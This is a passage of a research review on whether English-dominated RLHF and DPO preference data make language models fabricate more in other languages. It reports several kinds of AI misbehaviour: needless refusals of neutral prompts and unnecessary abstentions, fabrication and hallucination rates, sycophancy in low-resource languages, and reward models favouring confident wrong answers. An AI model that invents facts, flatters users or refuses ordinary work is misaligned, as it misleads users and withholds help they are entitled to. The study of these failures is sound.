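# English-heavy preference data in RLHF and the honesty and factuality of language models in other languages

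## Preference training, honesty and the hypothesis to be tested

Large language models generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Before releasing one as an assistant, a developer usually trains it on preference data, meaning records of which answer to a prompt a human or AI judge preferred. This preference training affects a model's tone, the length of its answers and how well it follows instructions. When a model lacks the answer to a question, the training can also affect whether its response acknowledges this or presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, which researchers call a hallucination.

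Most preference data concern English text, so preference training may discourage fabrication fairly well in English but less well in Swahili, Bengali or Hausa. This hypothesis is hard to test because models also learn fewer facts in languages with little digital text, and so will make more errors in those languages whatever the raters preferred.

### From one comparison to a changed model

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues on statistical grounds that this stage alone produces errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.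 Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training usually follows.

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a 2022 model built on GPT-3. As described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), about 40 contractors were hired to write example answers and rank the model's own answers. Suppose a prompt asks for the birth year of a little-known district official. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, trained on the example answers, writes between four and nine answers. One is "1952", with no hedge, and another is "I don't have reliable information about this." A contractor ranks all the answers, and the ranking is split into pairs, each with a preferred answer and a less preferred one.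 Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.

The developer then fits a reward model to these pairs. This is a second network, made from the SFT model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Fitting adjusts it until winners tend to score above losers. The contractors play no part in the final step. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the final step. The reward model scores answers to any Swahili prompts in that step even if no contractor ever compared two Swahili answers.

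### The formulas

The Bradley-Terry model connects scores with choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. The developer sets the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Those choices are noisy even in English, where InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

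The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model to train. A reward model therefore does damage when it scores an honest Swahili answer below an invented Swahili one, or too close to it, but not by giving all Swahili answers low scores.

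In the final step RLHF maximises

(expected reward) − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Rafailov and colleagues show that, in the exact solution, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

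To use invented numbers for the district official example, suppose that the SFT model makes up a year nine times for every time it admits ignorance, and that the reward model scores the admission 3β higher. The exact solution multiplies the nine-to-one ratio by e^(−3), about 0.05, which reduces it to 0.45 to one. Fabrication falls from 90% of answers to about 31%. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but the formula shows what changes the model's behaviour and how strongly.

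Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It treats β × log(new probability / starting probability) as an answer's reward, puts that into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on the pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

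### Factuality, honesty and calibration

Suppose a user asks for the official's birth year once in English and once in Swahili. The model may know the year in both languages, in one or in neither. In *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) start from such disparities and propose abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know") to keep them from causing hallucinations. In either language the model can also answer, guess or abstain, so a wrong year in Swahili could have several causes.

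Factuality concerns only whether the statement is true. Honesty concerns whether the statement matches what the model itself knows and how sure it is. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, draw the line with three quantities: the truth, the model's belief and its statement. Accuracy compares belief with truth, and honesty compares statement with belief. For a belief they take the answer that a model gives consistently when nobody puts pressure on it. The cases for the Swahili question look like this:

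| State of the model in Swahili | Answer | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the year | Gives it | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the year | Claims not to know | No year given | No |
| Has learnt a wrong year | Gives that year | No | Yes |
| Has no idea | States a guess as fact | Rarely | No |
| Has no idea | Gives a year and calls it a guess | Rarely | Yes |
| Has no idea | Says that it does not know | No year given | Yes |

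The hypothesis about English-heavy preference data is mainly about the fourth row. Not everyone would call the behaviour in that row dishonest. Ren and colleagues reserve the word "lie" for a statement that contradicts a belief, and a model with no idea of the year has no belief to contradict. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a wider definition of honesty, under which a model must recognise what it does not know and faithfully express what it does. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also counts fabrication as a breach of honesty. The wider definition fits the hypothesis because the narrow one would not count a birth year invented in Swahili as a lie if the model had no belief about the year.

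A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, when it reports 80% confidence, its answer has an 80% chance of being correct (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025). Judging calibration takes many questions, so one answer about one official cannot show whether a model is calibrated. A model that gets 70% of officials' birth years right in English and 30% in Swahili is equally calibrated in both languages if it reports 70% and 30% confidence, even though it is much less factual in Swahili. If it reports 70% in both, it is overconfident in Swahili, and its users get no warning that its Swahili answers are less accurate.

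Measuring honesty is harder than defining it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it requires comparing a model's output with its "belief", which they could not observe, so they measured truthfulness instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers lack insight into what a model takes to be true. Scoring can also introduce errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the reference list lacks a valid variant, a particular risk for names that two languages spell differently. A higher error rate in Swahili can therefore come from missing knowledge, learnt falsehoods, bad scoring or guesses that the model presents as facts, and only the guesses are relevant to the hypothesis.

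### The hypothesis as a chain

The argument has five links:

1. Preference training penalises fabrication.
2. Few of the comparisons are in languages other than English.
3. The reward signal in those languages is therefore weaker or noisier.
4. The penalty that a model learns in English carries over to them only in part.
5. The model fabricates more in other languages, even at equal knowledge.

The arithmetic from the district official example shows how a weak reward signal would lead to more fabrication. Suppose the SFT model behaves identically in both languages, giving nine fabricated answers for every admission of ignorance. If the admission's reward is higher by 3β in English but only by β in Swahili, preference training reduces fabrication to 31% in English and about 77% in Swahili. The same formula also allows a rival explanation, in which the SFT model fabricates more in Swahili before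 preference training begins, perhaps because it saw few Swahili examples of anyone declining to answer. If it starts at 19 fabricated answers per admission in Swahili, and the reward difference is 3β in both languages, it still fabricates about 49% of its Swahili answers after training, against 31% in English.

Each step in the argument can fail while the others hold, but if the first fails, and preference training does not improve honesty, the conclusion could reverse. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce hallucinations, but they also argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them may encourage guessing. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, makes the related point that matching human preferences does not establish truthfulness. If judges of English answers favour confident ones, then having less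 preference data in other languages would leave a model more honest in Swahili, for example, than in English, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The data may also be less English-heavy than the second link assumes. InstructGPT's dataset was over 96% English, and Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, describe high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent" in many languages. But they produced comparisons in 23 languages by translating prompts, generating answers with two models and ranking them with a reward model. Any developer can do the same without disclosing it.

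A reward model trained mostly on English preference pairs may still recognise a fabrication in German, so scarce data in a language does not necessarily mean a poor reward signal. It may also fail badly. *Relic* (2025) reports a reward model that scored unsafe answers above safe ones in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. Human judgements can also be unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, but some contractors used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. A contractor working that way can tell whether a Swahili answer is on topic, but would find it harder to check a birth year in it.

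Whether preference training carries over between languages is a separate question from how good the reward signal is, as DPO shows. If a developer runs DPO on English pairs only, the model gets no signal about Swahili answers, and its Swahili behaviour changes only because the two languages share parameters. In RLHF, Swahili prompts in the final step can add a direct signal, good or bad. InstructGPT gives an early hint that carry-over happens. It wrote a story about a time-travelling frog when asked in French, though very little of its fine-tuning data was non-English. It also often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Following instructions is a broad habit, however, and a model could transfer it fully while transferring little of the habit of admitting ignorance.

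Finally, models might fabricate more in other languages for reasons unrelated to preference data. The first four links could all be true and still contribute almost nothing to a gap that comes from pretraining. The words "even at equal knowledge" are therefore the most important part of the fifth link.

### Who has put the hypothesis forward

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, April 2026) comes close to stating the hypothesis. It lists human feedback "sourced predominantly from English-speaking annotators", along with training data and tokenization (the way a model splits text into units), among the factors that may make outputs differ across languages in quality, length, hedging and cultural framing. These differences do not include fabrication, but they include hedging, which is related to fabrication because it is how a model signals doubt.

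Baluta's paper states the hypothesis but should not count as evidence for it, because her experiment does not test the cause she names. She gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 12 prompts in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, three times each, and collected 216 answers. French answers averaged 266 words and German ones 205. When a prompt left it unclear who "they" were, the German answers asked for clarification in all three runs, while the Romanian ones mostly went straight to advice. These are real differences in how a model handles missing information, but Baluta alone judged the answers for quality, and she did not score them for truth. All six languages have plenty of training text. She also studied a single finished model without comparing it to a version from before preference training, so her results cannot show whether annotators, training data or tokenization caused the differences.

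Other authors have proposed similar hypotheses about safety. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argue that safety mechanisms remain "English-optimized" and cite a rise in harmful output from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) starts from the premise that English dominates alignment training, and reports that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, rises sharply in low-resource languages across six models. Sycophancy is closer to honesty, but this evidence has the same problem as the birth-year example. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) argues that earlier sycophancy research does not distinguish a model that knows the right answer and defers anyway from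 one that lacks the robustness to resist.

The sharpest contrast between two languages comes from *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 English prompts and no Swahili ones. The paper describes this as consistent with developers conducting RLHF and adversarial testing mostly in English, but notes that it could not inspect the mechanism. The prompts were neutral templates that a model had no good reason to refuse. If English-heavy training did cause the refusals, Swahili users got better behaviour because the effect did not carry over to their language.

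## Whether preference training penalises false claims in English

The hypothesis assumes that preference training reduces fabrication in English. If it doesn't, speakers of other languages lose no protection against it when the training's effects don't carry over to their languages. Whether a comparison trains a model against false claims depends largely on what the judge can check.

In the earlier question about the district official, a rater might have to choose between "1952" and an admission of ignorance. A rater who looks the official up, finds a different year and rejects "1952" adds an example that penalises invention. A rater with no time or no sources may well choose "1952" because it is specific and the admission seems unhelpful. The dataset records both choices in the same form.

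Suppose, for illustration, that raters who check choose the admission 95% of the time and raters who do not check choose it 20% of the time. If everyone checks, the admission's score settles about three points above that of "1952". If only one rater in five checks, the admission wins 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35% of comparisons, and its score settles about 0.6 points below. With β set to 1 and, as before, nine fabrications for every admission at the start, full checking cuts fabrication from 90% of answers to about 32%, while checking by one rater in five raises it to about 94%. Under these assumptions, preference training reduces fabrication only if more than 40% of raters check.

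### Early evidence

InstructGPT gave the first encouraging result. Ouyang and colleagues found that it made something up in 21% of cases on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a passage, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. The figure for GPT-3 was 41%. But a penalty for false claims is easiest to teach on such tasks, because raters can check the answer against the source text. The result is weaker evidence about facts that the prompt doesn't supply, such as a person's birth year. GPT-3 had gone through neither SFT nor RLHF, so the comparison measures their combined effect. InstructGPT still sometimes made up facts, and it gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

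Calibration, by contrast, tends to be good in pretrained models and to get worse during post-training, which covers SFT and preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 for this finding and tests it on newer models. It compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its main measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers of similar confidence, averaged across the groups with more weight on larger ones.

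Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, from about 68% to 72%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from about 0.06 to 0.19. ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 in the largest Llama, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smaller Gemma. The chat format, which marks the turns of user and assistant, added another 2.7 points to ECE. Models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on how the researchers asked, when the format presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. These results don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the instruction-tuned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

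### When a guess scores better than an admission

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage guessing because a guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. If only a right answer earns a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that even a blind guess on a four-option MMLU question earns 0.25 points on average.

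Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score only if p is greater than t. An equivalent rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. The blind guess now has an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2, while a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer.

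Stating the rule has not been enough to make models follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' own test abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, and they almost never abstained at any penalty.

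Benchmark grades differ from preference data but can shape a model in similar ways. Developers choose between candidate models partly by benchmark score, and some also train models directly on graded answers. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, this training does not favour declining to answer over guessing.

Reward models give more direct evidence about preference training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, most near the top of a public leaderboard. They worded each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A sensible reward model should rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, then the hedged wrong one, and the plain wrong one last. All five instead favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong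 one was plain, the models' accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average.

These reward models penalise false claims to some extent, since they can often distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But they also penalise expressions of doubt, whether or not the answer is true. A language model trained against them therefore learns to answer correctly when it can and to always sound certain. The penalty for doubt seems fairly superficial. Fein and colleagues found a single direction in the reward models' internal activations that separates hedged from plain answers. After they removed it, each model scored the hedged version higher on questions it had ranked wrongly and the plain version higher on questions it had ranked correctly. They did not compare "I don't know" with a wrong answer, which matters most for the birth-year question.

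*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models had a stronger preference for answers containing jargon or vague statements than human raters did. Vagueness is different from fabrication, but both hide what a model does not know.

### Separating preference training from supervised fine-tuning

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors, defined as wrong answers in which the model gave the words an average probability of at least 95%. Across 22,267 trivia questions, five pretrained models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and their instruction-tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061. The increases range from 10-fold to 35-fold, but the upper figure is uncertain because the paper reports a 35-fold increase for Qwen3-8B in one comparison and a 10-fold increase in another.

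Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the mathematics of DPO. For each pair, DPO widens the margin by which training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to that margin is −β × sigmoid(−β × margin), which approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Training therefore keeps widening the margin, even on pairs about facts that the model never learnt. Their modified version of DPO caps the margin, with a lower cap where the starting model was unsure. A pair that has reached its cap no longer changes the model.

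The experiments only partly support this account. Over ten passes of standard DPO on the same preference data, Mistral-7B's confident errors rose from 1,615 to a peak of 2,409 after the eighth pass. The version with a ceiling made 1,559 at that point, 35% fewer. After one pass, standard DPO had raised the count only to 1,630, and the ceiling reduced confident errors by at most 10.8% in the one-pass experiments. Repeating the data many times makes overconfidence much worse, but a single pass of DPO may add little to what SFT has already caused.

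Moon's study separates the stages most clearly. It covers four small open models whose developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after SFT and another after preference training. Moon measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. He also asked each checkpoint 1,000 short trivia questions under the rule with t = 0.75. The score per question is the share of right answers minus three times the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers is (share answered − score) / 4. The last column applies this formula to Moon's figures.

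| Model | Overconfidence, SFT → preference training | Abstained | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.18 → 0.26 | 48% → 70% | 33% → 15% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.19 → 0.25 | 5% → 6% | 38% → 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.10 → 0.24 | 3% → 3% | 47% → 44% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.16 → 0.25 | 7% → 12% | 50% → 46% |

Overconfidence rose in all four models, by 0.093 on average, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Yet all four also gave fewer wrong answers to the trivia questions. These results are compatible because overconfidence concerns the probabilities a model assigns to the multiple-choice options, which users never see, while the trivia result concerns the answers it states, such as a birth year. Rescaling each model's probabilities with one constant removed most of the added overconfidence, and the probabilities still distinguished better answers from worse ones about as well as before.

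For the first link, the last column matters more than the overconfidence. It suggests that preference training discourages false statements in English, strongly in OLMo 3 and weakly in the other three models. OLMo 3 improved mostly by abstaining more, and its share of right answers fell from about 19% to 16%. The evidence is limited because the models are small and have related training recipes, and because Moon compared existing checkpoints without controlling what went into them. All four models still scored below zero after preference training, so each would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

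### Abstaining too much

A model can also learn to abstain without learning when to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular", had much the same effect. The extra option changed little on ordinary four-option questions.

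Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have solved many of the problems on which they abstained. When the extra option was removed, the models got about 66% of those problems right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they had no solution, they could solve roughly a third of the problems. So many of the abstentions were unnecessary, but most may have reflected real uncertainty.

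The paper traces the habit mainly to SFT. It compares three versions of OLMo 3 7B: the pretrained model, the model after SFT, and the pretrained model after reinforcement learning without SFT. Adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" most in the SFT version and least in the reinforcement learning version. None of the three had gone through DPO, so the comparison doesn't show how preference training affects the habit. Moon's figures suggest that preference training strengthened abstention in OLMo 3 and left it almost unchanged in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2.

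Wording has a surprisingly large effect on abstention. When Moon added a line telling models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", average abstention at a threshold of t = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. Within that format, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offered phrase and hardly at all to the stakes. Instructing a Llama model to express uncertainty also did little good. Huang and colleagues found that this removed 5.6% of its confident errors but also about a third of its correct answers.

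If models learn to abstain mainly in SFT, a gap between English and Swahili is more likely to exist before preference training begins.

### Preference data that targets false claims

Developers can also instruct the judge to penalise false claims. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI judge to rate answers for honesty from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident answer that is entirely wrong gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. If a developer turns these ratings into preference pairs, "I don't know" beats the wrong answer "1952", and a hedged "1952" beats a plain one. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested wrongly preferred the plain answer to the hedged one.

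The scale also gives 3 to a confident answer with minor errors, so a pair built from it would not train a model to prefer an admission of ignorance to a mostly correct biography with one invented date. The scale also works only if the judge can identify 1952 as wrong. An AI judge with no reference answer may have no more accurate information about the official than the model it is judging.

Another approach uses no judge and rewards answers that a program can check. *Honesty over Accuracy* trains models by reinforcement learning with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Moon reports that models trained for one fixed penalty did well when that penalty was high, but a single model trained to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt responded to it only weakly.

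Moon used SFT to train OLMo 3 to answer trivia questions when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold, and otherwise to say "I don't know". At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions. When he put the line "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, it answered at least 93%. Moon did not test other languages, but if one extra English sentence can undo trained abstention, there is reason to doubt that it would hold in another language.

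Ravikumar describes work by Yin and colleagues in which targeted training with DPO made models less likely to call software tools that were not available to them, but also less useful.

### What other languages could lose

Fabrication remains common even in models with extensive post-training. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a set of 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, while GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% with search. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates do not describe the most capable current models.

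On research questions with web search, GPT-5.2 Thinking cited a source that did not exist in 6.4% of cases, but attributed something to a source that the source did not support in 51.6%. Unsupported claims are harder for a rater to catch because checking them means reading the source, whereas a quick search can expose an invented reference. In a separate test, models tended to abstain when asked about things that did not exist and to hallucinate about obscure things that did, such as rarely cited papers. The district official is a similarly obscure case. An English rater would also have trouble checking his birth year, so English preference data may do little to penalise inventing it.

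Preference comparisons are most likely to penalise false claims when the judge had the source text, a reference answer or time to look things up, or when the instructions ranked "I don't know" above a confident error. A language without such comparisons could lack that protection. Comparisons in which nobody checked the claims probably reward confident writing, so a language with few of them may be better off. InstructGPT's training data were almost entirely English, but the number of comparisons that involved any checking matters as much for the hypothesis as their language.

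Moon's figures allow a rough estimate of the possible effect. Suppose a model knew as much in Swahili as in English, but none of the change from preference training carried over to Swahili. With OLMo 3's numbers, it would give wrong answers to 15% of the trivia questions in English and 33% in Swahili. With OLMo 2's numbers, the gap would be only three percentage points.

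## How much preference data exists in each language

Preference data's coverage of a language can be measured by three counts: the number of comparisons, the number of prompts that speakers of the language wrote about local subjects, and the number of comparisons in which a factual error decided the preference. Dataset papers usually report the first, but the other two are much harder to establish. Local prompts matter because thousands of translated comparisons about American recipes do little to help a model answer a Swahili question about a district official in Tanzania. Even a comparison on that exact question teaches the model nothing about fabrication if both answers are factually correct and the judge picks the better-written one.

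### The number of comparisons

The early datasets were almost entirely English. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, which yields between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. If the InstructGPT dataset's English share of over 96% applies to these prompts, fewer than 1,320 were in other languages. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released the same year, is entirely in English, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier general-purpose datasets, of which only OpenAssistant (2023), a volunteer project, is multilingual. *Cultivating Pluralism* describes OpenAssistant as mostly English and Spanish.

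The larger non-English collections are recent. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released comparisons in 13 languages besides English. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released Community Alignment, with comparisons from five countries. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website run by the French government where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Others have translated English data, into five languages in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) and another five, including Swahili and Bengali, in *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026).

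| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | English share | Other languages | Judges | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Rankings on 33,000 prompts | Over 96% | Very few prompts in any | About 40 contractors | Customers' and contractors' prompts |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | 169,352 | 100% | None | 115 people | Original English |
| UltraFeedback (paired version) | 2023 | 61,135 | 100% | None | GPT-4 | Original English |
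| PRISM | 2024 | 27,172 | 99% | 1% in total | 1,500 people | Participants' own conversations |
| Aya general-purpose pairs | 2024 | About 60,000 | About 17% | French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian, Arabic | GPT-4 | Translated prompts, with one translated and one newly generated answer |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 | About 80% | 13, led by Chinese | Fluent speakers | Users' own prompts |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 | 34% | French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | 3,603 people | Set prompts and annotators' own |
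| compar:IA | 2026 | Over 250,000 | 9% | French (89%), traces of others | The public | Visitors' own prompts |
| *Language Chain in Alignment* | 2026 | About 18,000 | About 17% | Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili, Bengali | GPT-4, on the English originals | Machine-translated |

The figures for HH-RLHF and PRISM come from Zhang and colleagues, and the UltraFeedback count comes from Aakanksha and colleagues. The units differ between rows. Annotators for Community Alignment picked one answer out of four, so each choice gives three pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in preference data, counts these pairs, turning its sample of 3,144 English choices into 9,432 pairs. By the same method, all of Community Alignment has about 700,000 pairs.

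The data behind these totals are spread unevenly across languages. PRISM's 1% is about 270 comparisons. Of the 8,063 multilingual comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, about 2,400 (30%) are in Chinese and about 170 (2%) are in Indonesian, but none are in Hindi, Arabic, Bengali or Swahili. French has gained the most. It made up 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier open collection from a similar comparison website, and Termignon and colleagues now report several hundred thousand French prompts.

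Swahili and Bengali have about 3,000 pairs each in the table, all translated. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tests whether models internally separate good answers from bad ones. For low-resource African languages, it uses AfriSenti, a dataset that labels the sentiment of texts and contains no preferences between answers.

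Most open preference datasets released up to 2024 are English-heavy, and most other languages still have little preference data. French is now an exception, and the shortage is easing in Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. If this shortage were the main cause of fabrication, a model trained on the newer datasets should fabricate less in French well before it does in Swahili.

### Local subjects and factual errors

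A dataset with many comparisons may still contain little about facts. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment to capture differences in values. They produced most of the candidate answers by having a model write several at once that represented diverse values, because answers drawn independently from current models tend to express the same outlook. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another dataset of value preferences, notes that Zhang and colleagues also told annotators to raise subjects that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics. An annotator who chooses between a religious and a secular answer about grief, for example, is not judging whether either one is true.

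*From Preference Data to Personalization* gives a rough idea of how little such choices may teach a model about truth. It took prompts that contained a claim and graded whether each answer agreed with the user inappropriately. In the English part of Community Alignment, the preferred and rejected answers scored the same in 85.3% of pairs. The preferred answer was worse in 7.5% and better in 7.3%. The result for all languages together was similar. A model trained on these pairs would get almost no net push towards or away from inappropriate agreement. Such agreement is different from inventing a birth year, but a judge has to notice that a claim is wrong to penalise either.

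General-purpose data contain more factual questions, though fewer than the totals suggest. Ouyang and colleagues classified the customer prompts in the dataset for InstructGPT's reward model and found that nearly 46% were requests for generated text, such as a story, while 12.4% were open questions. If the mix was the same in other languages, the dataset had fewer than 165 open questions in all non-English languages combined.

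compar:IA is better placed, since its visitors type whatever they want to know. Science, technology and education account for 32% of its prompts, politics and government for 6%, and culture and cultural geography for 5%. Many of these presumably concern France, but the categories do not separate French subjects from foreign ones.

Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and to label each harm as global or local. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. Its full harm is clear only to a reader who knows that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the education system has left out. Local harms made up 34% of the prompts overall, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. If factual questions divide in a similar way, a dataset of translated English prompts could miss between a fifth and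 a half of what speakers ask about. The native speakers' prompts have no ranked answers, although some accounts of multilingual preference data include them. The comparisons the researchers trained on came from AI models.

The table doesn't show how often a factual error decided the preference, but annotators' explanations in two of the datasets could help measure this. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference justified every choice in 10 to 50 English words, whatever the language of the prompt, and those for Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices. A researcher could count how many of these explanations mention a false claim for each language.

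Most languages probably have few comparisons that were decided by a factual error. If, for illustration, one comparison in ten was, HelpSteer3-Preference would have about 240 such comparisons in Chinese and 17 in Indonesian. The number in which annotators preferred an admission of ignorance to an invented answer would be smaller still.

### Native annotators

Developers can get non-English comparisons by asking native or fluent speakers to compare responses, translating English pairs, or using an AI judge. Each method handles factual content differently.

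Fluent speakers can catch errors that a translator or a model would miss, but they are expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgements of each pair, encouraged annotators to check claims on the web, and forbade them from using language models. Agreement was high in every subset, at 0.857 for the multilingual one and about 0.895 for the English ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

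The multilingual judgements were also milder. They clustered near the middle of a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, while English judgements clustered around a clear preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators and may have trained them to judge more cautiously, and because the multilingual prompts were older and probably easier, so the two answers differed less. Reward-model training excluded pairs whose ratings averaged zero, the middle of the scale. The multilingual subset may therefore supply fewer usable comparisons than its total of 8,063, for reasons unrelated to language.

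The cleaning rules may also remove evidence about false claims. The researchers kept only the three judgements of each pair that agreed most. If four annotators prefer a confident "1952" and a fifth looks the official up, finds that the year is wrong and strongly prefers the answer that admits not knowing, this rule discards the only judgement based on a check. The researchers also removed any pair that an annotator had marked as having no valid answer, so if both answers invent a year and one annotator notices, the model learns nothing from that pair. Both rules are reasonable ways to reduce noise and also apply to English, but they do more damage in languages where fewer annotators can check the claims.

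compar:IA gets its native judgements free of charge, from visitors who need no account and receive no pay. Schools and universities use it widely. A pupil who asks a question in order to learn the answer is badly placed to spot a false one, although two answers with different dates side by side do at least warn that one of them is wrong. Licence terms limit the data's use further. Developers may analyse the answers of proprietary models and some open ones, but may not train on them.

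### Translated pairs

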